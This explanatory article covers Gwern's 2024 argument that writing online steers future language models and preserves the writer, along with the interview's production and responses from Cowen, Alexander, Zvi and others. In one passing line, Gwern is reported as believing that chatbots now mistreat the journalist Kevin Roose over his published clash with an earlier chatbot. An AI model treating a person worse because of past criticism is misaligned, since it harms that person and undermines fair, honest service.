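# Gwern's claim that writing online helps shape future AI models

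## Who is Gwern, and how was the 2024 interview made?

Gwern Branwen, who usually goes by Gwern, is a pseudonymous American writer and independent researcher who publishes essays on Gwern.net. In November 2024 Gwern argued on a podcast that people who publish text online are in effect voting on what future AI models become, and also preserving something of themselves in those models. He meant large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and learn from very large amounts of text, much of it from public websites.

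Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often talks to people in AI research, conducted the interview. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Gwern* (2024) came out on 13 November and runs for an hour and 36 minutes, with a little over four minutes on writing and AI. In the video, a friend of Patel's speaks Gwern's words, and an avatar appears on screen in the friend's place.

### From Wikipedia to the scaling hypothesis

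Gwern learned to write by editing Wikipedia. He writes in *About Gwern* that he started in January 2004, has made more than 90,000 edits, worked on hundreds of articles and served for a time as an administrator. The Signpost (2024), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteer editors, reported almost 100,000 edits when it covered the interview. Some days he edited for twenty minutes and other days for eight hours. He would fall into what he calls a rabbit hole, read everything available on some obscure subject, and compile the results into an article. He told Patel that this taught him more than school or college had, and that he would once have done on Wikipedia everything he now does on his own site.

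Gwern says he left Wikipedia because its editors grew hostile to long, detailed contributions and readier to delete them. He traces the change to the Seigenthaler affair of 2005, when a hoax biography of an American journalist was discovered on Wikipedia. Gwern.net came next, and its first big success was a plain account, with screenshots, of how to order from Silk Road, an online drug market that people had until then mostly discussed at second hand. The home page lists AI, psychology and statistics as the main subjects, and says the best-known pieces are about AI scaling, neural networks that produce poetry and anime pictures, darknet markets and Bitcoin, blinded self-experiments, and memory training. Gwern keeps expanding many of the essays for years. One that Patel singled out, on why crude ways of learning survive underneath cleverer ones, began as a piece about why corporations do not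 evolve. Gwern added neural networks and the purpose of pain as he read further.

Patel wanted to talk mainly about AI, and in particular about Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Gwern wrote it after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was then the largest neural network anyone had trained, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Gwern remembers opening Twitter to find people complaining that it did not even beat the best existing systems, and being angry enough to write a reply, which became the essay. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that intelligence arises from simple neural units and simple learning algorithms once they have enough computing power and enough varied data. AI would therefore keep improving as researchers made the same kinds of network larger, without waiting for a deep insight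 into how minds work.

Gwern credited the idea to a few pioneers of neural-network research, and had himself disbelieved it for years. When he read the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil in the mid-2000s, he thought it was magical thinking to suppose that a big enough computer would bring the right algorithm into existence. His doubt faded over a long run of papers in which the networks kept getting bigger and doing more. GPT-3 then served as the test, because if scaling did not work, so large a jump in size should have produced something dull. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Gwern judged that the hypothesis had held up, and recalled that the consensus on GPT-3 at its release had been that it was a disappointing paper. Patel introduced him as one of the first people to see the scaling of LLMs coming. Patel's later remark that Gwern was one of very few people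 outside OpenAI who had a detailed account of it in 2020 fits the history better.

### How a language model learns

Gwern's remarks about writing rest on how developers train an LLM, which happens in two main stages. The first and largest is pretraining. Developers assemble a body of text, called the training data or corpus, and software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one in two gives a penalty of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program shifts the parameters very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across the whole corpus. GPT-3 had no other training, yet,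 as *The Scaling Hypothesis* stresses, it could do some arithmetic, translate into English and pick up new tasks from a few examples. But a model fresh from pretraining only continues whatever text it receives, in any voice. The second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, in which answers that score well receive a reward and become more likely. In this stage they shape how the model behaves, including the values it expresses. To show the proportions, Gwern's essay borrows an image from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which learning from raw data is the cake, learning from worked examples is the frosting, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. In a note added to the interview afterwards, Gwern writes that AI companies now do reinforcement learning in earnest, though it still depends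 on a strong pretrained model.

### From a private conversation to a video

Gwern Branwen gives the fullest account of how the episode came about in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, which reprints the transcript with notes on the production. He and Patel had met at a private conference and got on well. Patel was interviewing more and more people connected with scaling, and Gwern wanted to record his small part in the history of scaling, help a podcaster he respected, and satisfy the people who kept telling him to go on a podcast.

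His one condition was that Patel publish only a text transcript, with no audio or video. Patel could ask about anything. Gwern's reasons were privacy, past attacks on him or his family, and the long-term direction of cybersecurity, by which he presumably means that a recording, once public, only becomes easier to exploit. In the interview he says a pseudonym protects him from retaliation, such as someone mailing heroin to his home or making a false report that sends armed police there. But he thinks it matters more that readers who cannot place an author in advance have to read at least a little before they dismiss the work.

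Gwern has had a hearing impairment since birth, and it affects his speech. He learned many words from books and still mispronounces some of them, and he has what he calls a deaf accent, which strangers tend to mistake for a foreign one. On that trip alone, at least three people had asked him where he was really from. He told Patel that he dislikes doing podcasts partly because he has no confidence that he sounds nearly as good as he writes. The production notes do not list this as a reason for the text-only condition, so it is safer to treat it as a reason he avoids podcasts in general. His distinctive speech would also make a recording of his real voice much easier to identify than most people's.

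The conversation took place in August 2024, while Gwern was visiting the San Francisco Bay Area, and lasted several hours. Afterwards the two of them prepared a transcript, moving some questions around, cutting padding and adding links. It came to more than 15,000 words, which shocked Gwern a little. Under the original terms, the project would have ended with the transcript.

Patel then asked to make a video anyway, because people like videos and apparently hardly anyone who watches his podcast would ever read a transcript. According to Gwern's notes, several attempts using voice actors, computer-graphics services and voice synthesis did not work out. The eventual plan was for Patel to re-enact the conversation with his friend Chris Painter, who would speak Gwern's lines, because two friends would have better chemistry. An avatar would then replace Painter on screen. Gwern found the plan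 hilarious and was not sure it was a good idea, but Patel went ahead.

Patel gives a much shorter account on the episode page for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Gwern*. He writes that he proposed interviewing Gwern in person and having Painter voice the words afterwards, and that this amused Gwern enough to make him agree. This suggests that the re-enactment was part of the agreement from the start. In Gwern's account, the idea came up only after the transcript existed and other methods had failed. Patel may simply have compressed events for an episode blurb. Gwern's order is more likely, since it accounts for the failed attempts and the original condition.

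The video is a performance of an edited text. Patel is performing too, asking Painter questions he had asked Gwern months before. He tells viewers at the start, "This isn't his voice. This isn't his face. But these are his words." That is fair, although editing made the words smoother and changed their order somewhat from when Gwern first spoke them. Two versions of the text exist, which matters to anyone quoting the interview. The one on Gwern.net has later additions in square brackets, including a paragraph comparing old and new graphics chips that is not in the podcast's transcript.

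### The voice, the avatar and the audience

A human, Painter, provided the voice throughout, but many people who saw the episode thought it was computer-generated. According to Gwern, a fair number of viewers criticised the "AI voice" as robotic and unconvincing. The episode's written description had named Painter all along, but in his on-camera introduction Patel says only that the voice is not Gwern's and that the face is an avatar. A viewer could easily conclude from this that a computer had made both. Gwern occasionally passed the complaints on to Painter, who had a T-shirt made with a logo and the words "I AM NOT GWERN", and wore it.

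The production had already tried synthetic speech and given up on it, so the voice these viewers criticized as synthetic was its human replacement. Painter's delivery may be part of the reason. Language Log's *AI Spontaneities?* (2026), a post on a linguistics blog, observes that text-to-speech systems are getting better at imitating fluent reading and rehearsed presentation but still fail to capture how people talk in spontaneous conversation. The blog had made a similar point two years earlier about a project to recreate old US Supreme Court arguments from transcripts. Painter was also working from a transcript, one that its editors had already stripped of padding. If he delivered it as cleanly as it reads, he was speaking in the register that machines imitate best, next to an artificial face. That would help explain why his real voice sounded fake, but this is a guess about the episode,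 which the post does not discuss.

Gwern says that Patel's viewers seemed to love the episode, and that when people mentioned having seen it, he asked what they thought and the answers were uniformly positive. When clips circulated again on Twitter in mid-2026, most of the comments were extremely negative, and Gwern wonders whether opinion has changed. It may have, but the two groups are not comparable. People who bring up an interview with the man who gave it are mostly going to be polite or already fond of his work, whereas clips reach strangers who have not chosen to watch a ninety-minute podcast. Gwern also does not specify what the comments attacked. They could as easily have been about the avatar or its voice as about his opinions, so they do not necessarily show disagreement with what he said about writing for AI.

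The interview also raised money for Gwern to move to San Francisco, which nobody seems to have planned at the start. Towards the end of the conversation, Patel asked what it would take for him to move there. Gwern answered that it was mostly money stopping him, and that he would go in a heartbeat if he had $50,000 to $100,000 a year to keep writing full time. Patel later persuaded him to set up a donation page, and the published episode directed viewers to it. The response far exceeded Gwern's expectations. He received a six-figure sum in donations and many offers of short-term housing, and he brought the move forward. From May 2025 he was spending much more of his time in the Bay Area.

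## What did Gwern say about writing for AI, and why?

Patel's question about writing came from a comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, where Gwern had written that there had never been a more "vital hinge-y time to write". A hinge-y time is one when small acts have unusually large effects, and the word comes from philosophers' discussions of the "hinge of history". *Blog Posts*, an index on Gwern.net, dates the comment to 21 August 2024. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted part of it that month as *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024), and Gwern later put the whole comment on his own site.

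### The comment of August 2024

In the comment, Gwern considers whether people should still publish text where automated programs can collect it for training. He grants that there are reasons not to. A model may recognize the author of an unsigned text, an ability he and others call truesight. Analysts can also unmask a pseudonymous writer from statistics of style, and some people morally object to LLMs training on their words. He still thinks not publishing is worse on balance, because people who stop writing erase their values, preferences, goals and identity from the future, by which he means LLMs.

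Gwern thinks much of the value of recent writing comes from getting things into LLMs. He would pay to make sure Gwern.net is in the training data. He uploads source code to GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and adds a lot of documentation, reasons and examples so that later models will suit the way he works. He thinks this is well worth the effort, because he does a little writing and every LLM company in the world then competes to make its models more like him and more useful to him.

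Gwern also says others pass up the bargain because the threats come first and the payoff comes late, so short-sighted or cautious people go quiet. In a summary line added to the republished version, *You Should Write More Online*, he calls this an especially good time to write because everyone else is foolishly going into hiding. Presumably he means that when fewer people write, those who continue supply a larger share of the text.

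### What Gwern told Patel

Patel asked whether the comment meant that each writer slightly influences the shoggoth. (A shoggoth is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and people in AI use the name for the alien system they imagine behind a chatbot's friendly manner.) He also asked whether it meant that a writer's values and persona persist somewhere in "latent space", the numerical form in which a model represents what it has learned. Gwern said he meant both.

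The first reason Gwern gave was that writing helps steer future models. "By writing, you are voting on the future of the Shoggoth," he said, and he described the currency as tokens that it has to predict. The comparison closely fits how pretraining works, since each token in the corpus changes the model's parameters very slightly. Unlike voters in an election, though, some people contribute millions of tokens and most contribute hardly any.

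Gwern said that people who don't write abdicate the future or their role in it. They may vote for their favorite politician, pick up litter and recycle, but "the future doesn't care about you." He said that only people in a handful of key roles or at a leading AI company have ways to influence the shoggoth more, and that everyone else's influence rounds off to zero. He probably meant everyone else's influence by means other than writing, since otherwise the writing he had just recommended would be pointless for them. He added that things people value or want that aren't reflected online don't exist as far as the AI is concerned, and that this is "dangerously close to won't exist."

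Gwern told Patel that a writer gains "a sort of immortality" and creates a future self as well as a persona. He asked what self people are showing the LLMs, and how the LLMs will treat them later. As a warning, he cited the journalist Kevin Roose, whom he believes chatbots now mistreat because of a published clash with an earlier chatbot. More hopefully, he said people can write as the persona they would like to become.

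### The case for steering

The argument for steering depends on four premises: models learn from public text, values missing from that text are missing for the models, text published early may count for more than text published later, and most people have no other way to affect what AI becomes. Gwern offers very little argument for these premises, which is normal for a forum comment and a podcast answer, but some of them need an argument much more than others.

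Gwern assumes that models learn from public text, and in general they do. But any particular page may be left out, and his offer to pay for a place in the corpus suggests he knows this. In another LessWrong thread, he mentions that models keep flagging his site's special link notation as a syntax error. He infers that they were trained on the finished web pages, not on the source files where the notation appears.

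The premise about missing values is less convincing. Gwern limits it to values that nobody has expressed in text yet, which excludes most of what most people care about, because it is already all over the internet. Someone who thinks parents should be kind to their children adds almost nothing by posting about it. The argument is stronger for people with unusual tastes or commitments, but even then, a model can often work out an unstated preference from related ones, and users can tell it what they want. Gwern also goes from saying that unwritten values don't exist for the AI to saying that they won't exist at all, which assumes that AI will determine much of what the future contains. He clearly expects AI to become very powerful, but he doesn't defend that step here.

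The premise about early text comes from the comment, where Gwern asks who knows how important it will be to be in the "initial seed training datasets". He is thinking of models that bootstrap by training on material AI systems have produced, such as synthetic data, simulated worlds and whole AI civilizations. Human text would start this process and then matter less and less as a direct input. But a leaning the first model picked up from human text could pass into the text it writes, then into a second model trained on that text, and so on.

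The long-term effect then depends on how much of a leaning each generation of models passes to the next. Suppose each generation keeps half of it. After five generations, about 3% is left. If each generation instead strengthens it by a fifth, it ends up about two and a half times as strong. These figures are illustrative, and Gwern gives none. *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an essay in the US magazine The American Scholar, also treats what gets passed on as the main uncertainty. Human writing could lose influence if smarter systems rely less on their training text and more on their own reasoning. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, told the magazine that the influence left to humans in that case feels "rather uninspiring".

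Gwern supports his claim that most people have no other way to influence AI only by contrasting writing with voting and recycling. Voting is harder to dismiss than recycling, because governments can regulate the companies that train the models. He may think politics moves too slowly to matter in the few years he expects to have, but he doesn't make that argument.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that writing has some effect, which could be tiny. The comment's partial answer is that a very small chance of a large effect may be worth taking if it requires little effort. The more immediate benefit, a model that has seen his code and handles it better, doesn't depend on early text counting for more.

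### The case for self-preservation

An anonymous post can steer a model, because a value can influence the model without being connected to anyone. But to preserve a person, the model has to connect many texts to that person, which is why Gwern talks about writing under "stable nyms", names or pseudonyms that a writer keeps for years.

As evidence, Gwern reports that models in 2024 could already identify his anonymous comments, imitate his style, and bring up a "Gwern" character unprompted. The ability to recognize an author is also the first danger on his list of reasons not to write. But a model that has learned enough about a writer to identify their anonymous comments has also learned enough to preserve something of them. He adds that humans don't seem too complex to reconstruct, though a future system would need something to work from. Some people call reconstructing a person from their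 records, instead of from a brain scan, "beta uploading". Gwern finds the phrase ugly and prefers "apotheosis", which means becoming a god.

In the interview, Gwern is more specific about what would survive. Patel cited the Vesuvius Challenge, a contest to read charred Roman scrolls with scanners and machine learning, as a case of recovering more of the past than anyone had thought possible. He asked what historians in a superhuman future would still be unable to find out about the present. Gwern answered that the stable, long-term characteristics a person would keep after amnesia from a blow to the head will "definitely" be recoverable from traces of their writing, unless they have destroyed everything. Things that people ordinarily forget won't be, such as the events of their own lives, how they felt at a particular time, or what they thought of a movie. On this view, the things worth writing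 down are those that would go in a diary, since temperament can be recovered from other writing.

The division is sensible, but "definitely" is too strong. People write selectively, and someone who is timid in company can write fearlessly. Gwern's advice to write as the persona one would like to become makes this problem worse, because a future system would then recover that persona rather than the actual person.

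He seems to know this. He ends the comment with passages from "Borges and I", a short piece in which the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges describes the famous author Borges as a separate person who takes over everything he has while falsifying and magnifying it. The narrator expects to perish, with only "some instant of myself" surviving in the other man. This is a serious reservation about the comment's earlier paragraphs, which describe how writing preserves the writer. Gwern told Patel that he didn't understand the piece as a child but thinks he does now.

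The American Scholar gives a bolder version of the idea, in which a superintelligence learns to recreate individual people from their records even after humanity has died out. Gwern may believe this could happen, but he doesn't describe it in the comment or in this part of the interview, so it is safer not to count it as part of his argument there.

### How Gwern decides what to write

A few minutes earlier, Patel had asked how Gwern planned to spend the next few years if AGI was coming. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Gwern said he takes on a project if he would enjoy it regardless of what AI can do, if he is doing only the human part and leaving the rest for a later AI, or if he is writing down something that hasn't been written down, which would help "the future AI versions of me". He has been trying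 to avoid everything else.

He works on the design of his website, for example, because he enjoys it. When Patel mentioned people who think he should spend those hours writing more, he said his only defense was that he likes it. Doing only the human part means sketching what he wants, why it would be good and how to do it, then waiting for an AI that can carry it out. The unwritten things are mostly preferences, desires, evaluations and judgments. His slogan for these is "the AI cannot eat ice cream for you". Only the person eating can decide which flavor they like, and an answer from anything else would be worthless because it wouldn't be that person's preference.

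A model might still guess the flavor correctly. Gwern says stable traits can be recovered from writing, and if so, some tastes presumably can be too. But a guess is right only if it matches what the person prefers, so the model can predict the preference but can't replace it. Gwern expects choosing to be his own last job, and he joked to Patel that just before the nanobots start eating him, he will be telling his AI minions which of their essays he likes best.

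By this rule, he said, many current projects have almost no lasting value. They will be useful for two or three years at best before an AI could do them. He suggested 2028, which he called the Anthropic timeline, as a starting point for personal planning. Being wrong would do little harm, because anyone who had written down a project instead of doing it could do it later. In the comment, he sets the horizon at four years and tells writers to ask whether they would still be doing the work now if they knew an LLM could do it by then, and whether the text is useful for an LLM to learn. The rule he gave Patel doesn't require the text to be useful to an LLM, since a project can qualify just by being fun.

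Besides the documented code, Gwern has written a *Manual of Style* for Gwern.net, "intended primarily for third-parties like LLMs". In it, he asks for code comments that explain why something was done and why an alternative wasn't. A LessWrong user assumed that he had written the guide for the training data and didn't literally paste it into a model. Gwern replied that he did mean the final version to be used that way. Models should be able to read it in a prompt, or fetch it from the internet while they work, and follow it as if they had never seen anything else of his. The guide is therefore writing for AI that would work even if no company ever trained on it.

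A 2025 overview of his work, *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, refers to the interview and the comment. Among other projects, it proposes teaching an LLM to interview people about their psychology, choosing the questions that would most help it understand them. Such interviews would be one way to record the passing thoughts and feelings that he thinks nobody can recover afterwards.

### The wording, and the usual summary

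People quote the voting remark in two forms. In the published transcript, Gwern calls tokens "one of the few currencies" the shoggoth acknowledges. In a machine transcript of the audio of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Gwern Branwen* (2024), the phrase is "some of the few currencies". In the spoken version, people who don't write are "kind of abdicating" the future, and missing values "basically don't exist" for the AI. The published text has neither qualifier. The American Scholar quotes the spoken form. Its softer wording is weak evidence of what Gwern meant, because Painter was re-enacting the conversation and may have added the extra words. The published text is better to quote because Gwern helped to edit it.

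The phrase "writing for the AIs" doesn't appear in either the spoken or the published interview. The closest matches are a cross-reference to "Writing for the LLMs" and an introduction that mentions "writing for LLM training corpora", both of which Gwern added around the transcript on his site. Others made the phrase familiar, including the economist Tyler Cowen in a Bloomberg column and the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. Alexander separates three meanings: teaching AIs what you know, presenting arguments in the hope that AIs come to believe them, and helping AIs model you well enough to recreate you. Gwern's documented code is an example of teaching, and his remarks on immortality concern recreation. He says much less about persuasion. He wants his values represented in the text but doesn't suggest that anyone try to argue a model into them.

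Gwern is usually, and accurately, described as writing partly for training data. A reader who saw only his comment could fairly make a stronger claim, but in the interview he treats enjoyment as reason enough to write, and he still has human readers in mind. When Patel asked what role he would like to play in people's lives, Gwern said he hoped they would leave his site as slightly better people, with the idea that they could write things too.

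## How did readers and other writers respond?

### The first replies

The first readers to reply to Gwern's August 2024 comment mostly took it as practical advice. One LessWrong user said the comment had inspired them to release an entire website into the public domain, with a permissive licence as a fallback for countries where that isn't legally possible. This removes one reason for a company to leave the site out of its training data, but doesn't guarantee that the site will be included. Another user wondered where to post, and thought Reddit and GitHub would probably work if the text could get through the filters.

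A third answered Gwern's question for writers, whether a text is useful for an LLM to learn, with "All SEO spammers say yes." (SEO, search engine optimization, means getting pages to rank highly in search results.) The joke is a fair objection, because Gwern leaves writers to judge their own work. He doesn't seem to have replied. His other question, whether the writer would still bother if an LLM could do the same thing in four years, is better at ruling out spam, which LLMs could already produce in 2024, but spammers have no reason to ask it.

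Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reposted the comment on Marginal Revolution and added that a few people, though not many, have the "purpose of mind" to believe such a thing.

The podcast episode in November brought in more sceptical readers. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one of them quoted the remark about voting on the shoggoth's future and doubted that AI would displace human writing. Another said that a few careful blogs would have almost no effect. The doubt about displacement only slightly weakens Gwern's claim, since a model can learn from people's writing whether or not AI replaces any of it. The objection about scale is more serious, and Gwern's best answer is still that writing takes very little effort.

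Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly survey of AI news, called the interview a must-listen. But in *AI #91* he disagreed with Gwern's plan to write down projects and leave them for a later AI. He argued that nobody can count on the timeline, that people learn by doing, and that three years is plenty of time to get value from something. Gwern had already allowed for a wrong timeline, since people can do a postponed project later, but he had not accounted for the learning and the three years of use that someone loses by waiting.

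Zvi responded differently to the two halves of Gwern's claim. He thought recording what you want AIs to know about you was a good idea for personal purposes, because it preserves things you would otherwise forget and lets a future system simulate you better. He thought trying to influence the general path of AI minds was "not a great plan for almost anyone", although he admitted that there were no amazing alternatives. Gwern started from a similar premise, that most people have no better way to affect AI, but Zvi drew a different conclusion from it. He said most of the value of his blog still came from the humans reading it now.

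### Tyler Cowen and "writing for the AIs"

Tyler Cowen was one of the few people writing for AIs. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him at the Progress Conference in 2024, and Patel's description of the episode lists "him now writing for AIs instead of humans" among the topics. Metacast's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), a podcast listing, dates the episode to 9 January 2025, so the phrase was in use eight days before Cowen's Bloomberg column. In *Where should one post to get into the training data*, a LessWrong user asked how to reach every AI company at once and also treated "writing for the ai" as something people were already talking about.

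Cowen's column *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind* (2025) recommends that everyone who writes, including anyone who has ever posted on social media, count AIs as part of their audience. A newspaper reprinted it in full as *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*. Cowen's first reason is that writers can influence people through AIs. He uses LLMs at least ten times as much as Google and expects many others to do the same, so anyone who influences the models even slightly will reach the people who consult them. He also suggests being nice to AIs and recognizing their importance, because scholars tend to cite those who cite them and models trained on human writing may have picked up the same habit. On this theory, future AIs might rank Isaac Asimov above Ray Bradbury because Asimov was the one obsessed with robots. Cowen calls this part conjecture.

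Cowen's other main reason is to be remembered. Most writers are forgotten, even those famous in their lifetimes, but he thinks AIs will keep a model of how each one thought, and that grandchildren or later fans can consult it without paging through old books. After a man asked Cowen for advice on a video call, he told him that Cowen himself was better than the OpenAI model he had tried earlier, and Cowen immediately asked whether he was also better than the more advanced version.

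Gwern and Cowen give similar advice for different reasons. Cowen mostly treats AI as a way to reach present and future human readers, while Gwern wants to influence what the AI itself becomes. Gwern imagines immortality as a future self, whereas Cowen's version is closer to a very good reference service. Much of Gwern's case would still apply if people stopped asking chatbots questions, but most of Cowen's would not. They agree about what to record, though. Cowen tells writers to show how they feel, what upsets them and what they treasure, and Gwern also wants passing feelings written down.

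Cowen's milder version spread furthest. In June 2025 Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025) quoted a New Yorker article that dated "writing for the AIs" to an announcement Cowen made that January. The following month the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole recorded Cowen's sentence about intellectual immortality and, in *Quote for 2025* (2025), called it provocative at a time when many creators wanted their work kept out of training data. Philosophers were still discussing the passage the next spring, when Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era* (2026) offered it as one answer to academics who want their ideas to outlive them.

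### Did the idea start with Gwern?

The science and culture writer Dan Kagan-Kans credited Gwern in *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an essay published in The American Scholar on 29 October 2025. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, "all serious discussion of writing for AI goes back to" Gwern, and that Cowen was channelling Gwern in the Bloomberg column. The link to Cowen is well supported, since Cowen had reposted the comment five months before the column appeared.

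The blogger Nick Drozd made the argument about influence in June 2023, fourteen months before Gwern's comment. Drozd imagined that developers were training "the big one", a model that would take in all human text so far and dominate whatever anyone wrote afterwards. One response would be to stop publishing and mail handwritten pages to a small circle of friends. Drozd saw something noble in that, but thought it would be slow and would breed distrust. More importantly, the model would arrive anyway and would reflect other people's text. Drozd concluded that anyone who wants to influence the world through writing should get as much of it as possible into as many LLMs as possible. Drozd also made a version of Gwern's point about timing, describing an inflection point after which all text gets pushed in one direction.

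The post doesn't include the idea of preserving oneself, or Gwern's account of models training on the output of earlier models. Nothing suggests that Gwern had read the post. The idea follows quite easily from knowing how LLMs learn, and other people may well have had it. Kagan-Kans is right that Gwern spread it. Cowen, Patel and Kagan-Kans all took it from Gwern, and Scott Alexander came to it through Kagan-Kans.

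### Lasting influence and Pascal's wager

In The American Scholar, Kagan-Kans responds to the alignment researcher Adam Scholl, who doubted that human writing would keep much influence over smarter systems. Kagan-Kans argues that people who don't expect to change an election's result still vote because they think it matters to express their wishes. This is an odd defence of Gwern, who had told Patel that voting for a favourite politician was not enough. It also doesn't answer Scholl's doubt, because a duty to express a wish isn't evidence that the wish will have any effect. More helpfully, Kagan-Kans thinks he probably couldn't strongly influence a being far more intelligent than he is, except perhaps on simple, clear moral questions that don't depend much on intelligence.

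He applies Pascal's wager to resurrection. The original 17th-century argument holds that belief in God is rational because believers risk only some wasted piety for a chance at salvation. In his version, if you record yourself in writing and AI can one day recreate people, you or a close copy may live almost forever. If it can't, you have wasted some time but still written something that humans can read.

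Kagan-Kans himself raises the main objection, which is that some people would consider it a curse to be recreated by a machine in an unrecognizable future. For them the wager is reversed, so they shouldn't write at all. His only answer is that wanting to be forgotten is honourable and possibly a right. The wager also understates the potential harm of writing, since exposure can hurt an anonymous writer much more than a wasted afternoon would.

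The essay's gloomiest reason for writing for AI is that humans are giving up reading, so a novelist may have to choose between an AI reader and no reader. The Common Reader's *Is writing for AI the future of writing* welcomed this, arguing that poets once wrote for immortal fame and that writing for the future now largely means writing for AI. A commenter there objected that AI prefers its own writing, and that whenever they asked for feedback on an essay, it pushed them towards bullet points and away from digressions. Kagan-Kans's suggestion that later models might search every database for good forgotten writers partly answers this objection. The commenter doubted that current models could do this, but allowed that they might in a few years.

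### Scott Alexander's objections

Alexander answered the essay in the Astral Codex Ten post *Writing For The AIs*, and a podcast reading followed on 23 November 2025. He thought writing for AIs could in theory be one of the most influential things a writer does, but in practice it left him "mostly muddled and occasionally creeped out". He distinguished three meanings of the phrase (teaching, persuasion and recreation) and discussed each in turn.

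Scott Alexander does not object to writing as a way to teach AIs. GPT sometimes refers him to his own old posts, and he will consider them good work if it sends the next thousand curious people there too. But he expects that in a few years AIs will review the evidence and write an equally good summary without him. A reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, replied that the best explainers use tacit knowledge that usually isn't written down, and that an essay also argues about what matters in the evidence. Gwern had made much the same point about preferences with his slogan about ice cream.

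Alexander has more trouble with persuading AIs. On Astral Codex Ten, he asks whether a good argument for atheism would make future AIs more likely to be atheists. He expects not, because companies will train their models to be neutral on religion rather than leave it to the training text. Even if they didn't, the values they do train in would affect the models' religious opinions. If post-training changes or AIs overcome it, he still doubts that the essay would matter. In an AI that takes a weighted average of everything people have written about religion, one essay would count for little against thousands of years of other text, though he allows that a few people might get around this by publishing thousands of novels. A superintelligence that thinks the question through for itself would go far beyond anything the essay could add. Persuasion would therefore require an AI that a good essay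 can influence despite the rest of the corpus, and that couldn't do better by reasoning alone. Alexander doesn't know what theory of AI motivation would produce one.

His readers' best reply was that a superintelligence must learn from people before it surpasses them, and an essay could matter during that stage. Gwern's remark about "initial seed training datasets" makes the same point. One reader compared an AI's intelligence to the sum of what a hundred million people have written. If each person's writing counts as a 4, changing one 4 to a 5 makes the total larger. The increase is only one part in 400 million, so the reply does little to answer the objection that one writer's work is drowned out by everyone else's.

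Another reader questioned the weighted average, pointing out that a model can write dialogue for characters of every religion. It might therefore use arguments for atheism mainly when it plays an atheist, and a better essay would improve that portrayal without changing the model's opinions. Someone answered that an AI acting in the world can't stay uncommitted, since a research agent, for example, has to decide whether to stop work on the Sabbath.

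Alexander has no practical objection to being recreated, but he hates the idea. When AIs imitate his style, they reproduce the quirks he dislikes most. He doesn't want to be like an ape in a zoo, with people playing with models of early bloggers, and he doubts that even a superintelligence could tell him apart from others with similar opinions and style. In the comments, someone asked how he would feel if future AIs had no information about his writing. In a reply that was apparently his own, he said he would feel mildly worse, but that Shakespeare has lasted four hundred years because people stayed interested, and that a writer only needs to remain available for this to happen. This is also a good reply to Cowen, since writers can keep their work available without aiming any of it at AIs.

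Alexander is attracted only by the thought that a model of him might pull an AI towards his values, and he has moral doubts about that. He divides values into a shared foundation, such as freedom, fairness and mutually beneficial trade, and the different lives people build on top of it. He argues that an AI that consults simulated humans about their values must already have much of the foundation, and that the rest, by definition, shouldn't be imposed on others. He considers an AI that puts some questions to a vote of all humans, living and dead, but he thinks a short list of moral opinions would be more useful for that than a whole writing career. He also isn't sure he should get a vote if everyone in the year 3000 wants to abolish love. When a well-connected acquaintance who planned to train AIs on great works of literature and ethics invited him to recommend books, he couldn't name one.

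Gwern doesn't appear to have replied to this. Drozd's post contains the most useful answer, which is that a writer who stays out doesn't leave later generations free to choose, because the model will learn from everyone else. That weakens the case for silence, but Alexander can accept it and still doubt that his tastes should bind anyone. His readers raised coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky under which an AI would work out what people would want if they were wiser and had argued it through. The proposal is meant to avoid fixing one century's values forever, but another reader pointed out that people might never agree, however long they had.

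### Narrower cases for and against

Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software engineering, kept only the part of the idea that Alexander found least objectionable. In *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, he says he writes to spread a few specific ideas about tech companies, and doesn't care whether people read them on his site or in a chatbot's answer. His example is "glue work", the under-rewarded coordination that holds a team together, which Tanya Reilly popularized in a talk. When he asked GPT-5 about coordination work, it used the term straight away. He thinks this happens because models learn from all the discussion of a popular piece as well as the piece itself. If so, the surest way to reach an AI is to interest humans first, which supports Zvi's view of where the value lies.

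Goedecke therefore recommends writing more, avoiding paywalls and page designs that automated programs can't read, and otherwise writing as usual. He rejects Cowen's advice to be nice to AIs, comparing it to being nice to Google in the hope of a higher ranking. He is probably right about training, which adjusts the model to predict flattering and unflattering text alike. Cowen's conjecture could still hold for a finished model choosing among sources it has just looked up, but Cowen offered no evidence that it does. Goedecke also agrees with Alexander that trying to shape the personality of future AIs is pointless, and adds that if it did work, the AI companies would take over the process. In his comment, Gwern welcomes companies competing to make their models more like him, but he doesn't consider what happens if they would prefer something else.

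In the 2026 LessWrong post *Don't write for LLMs, just record everything*, RobertM went further and argued against most of the practice. He first considers when public writing could save anyone by serving as a backup of them. People won't need the backup if they build a friendly superintelligence soon, because they will stop dying involuntarily, and the backup is very unlikely to help if they build a hostile one. It could therefore matter only if the friendly one arrives after your death and you haven't had your brain preserved. RobertM is equally doubtful about passing on values. If one bit of your preferences got into a hostile system whose preferences take 10,000 bits to describe, you would not get anything near 0.01% of the future you want, because a world that matches one of your preferences and misses the rest may be worth almost nothing to you.

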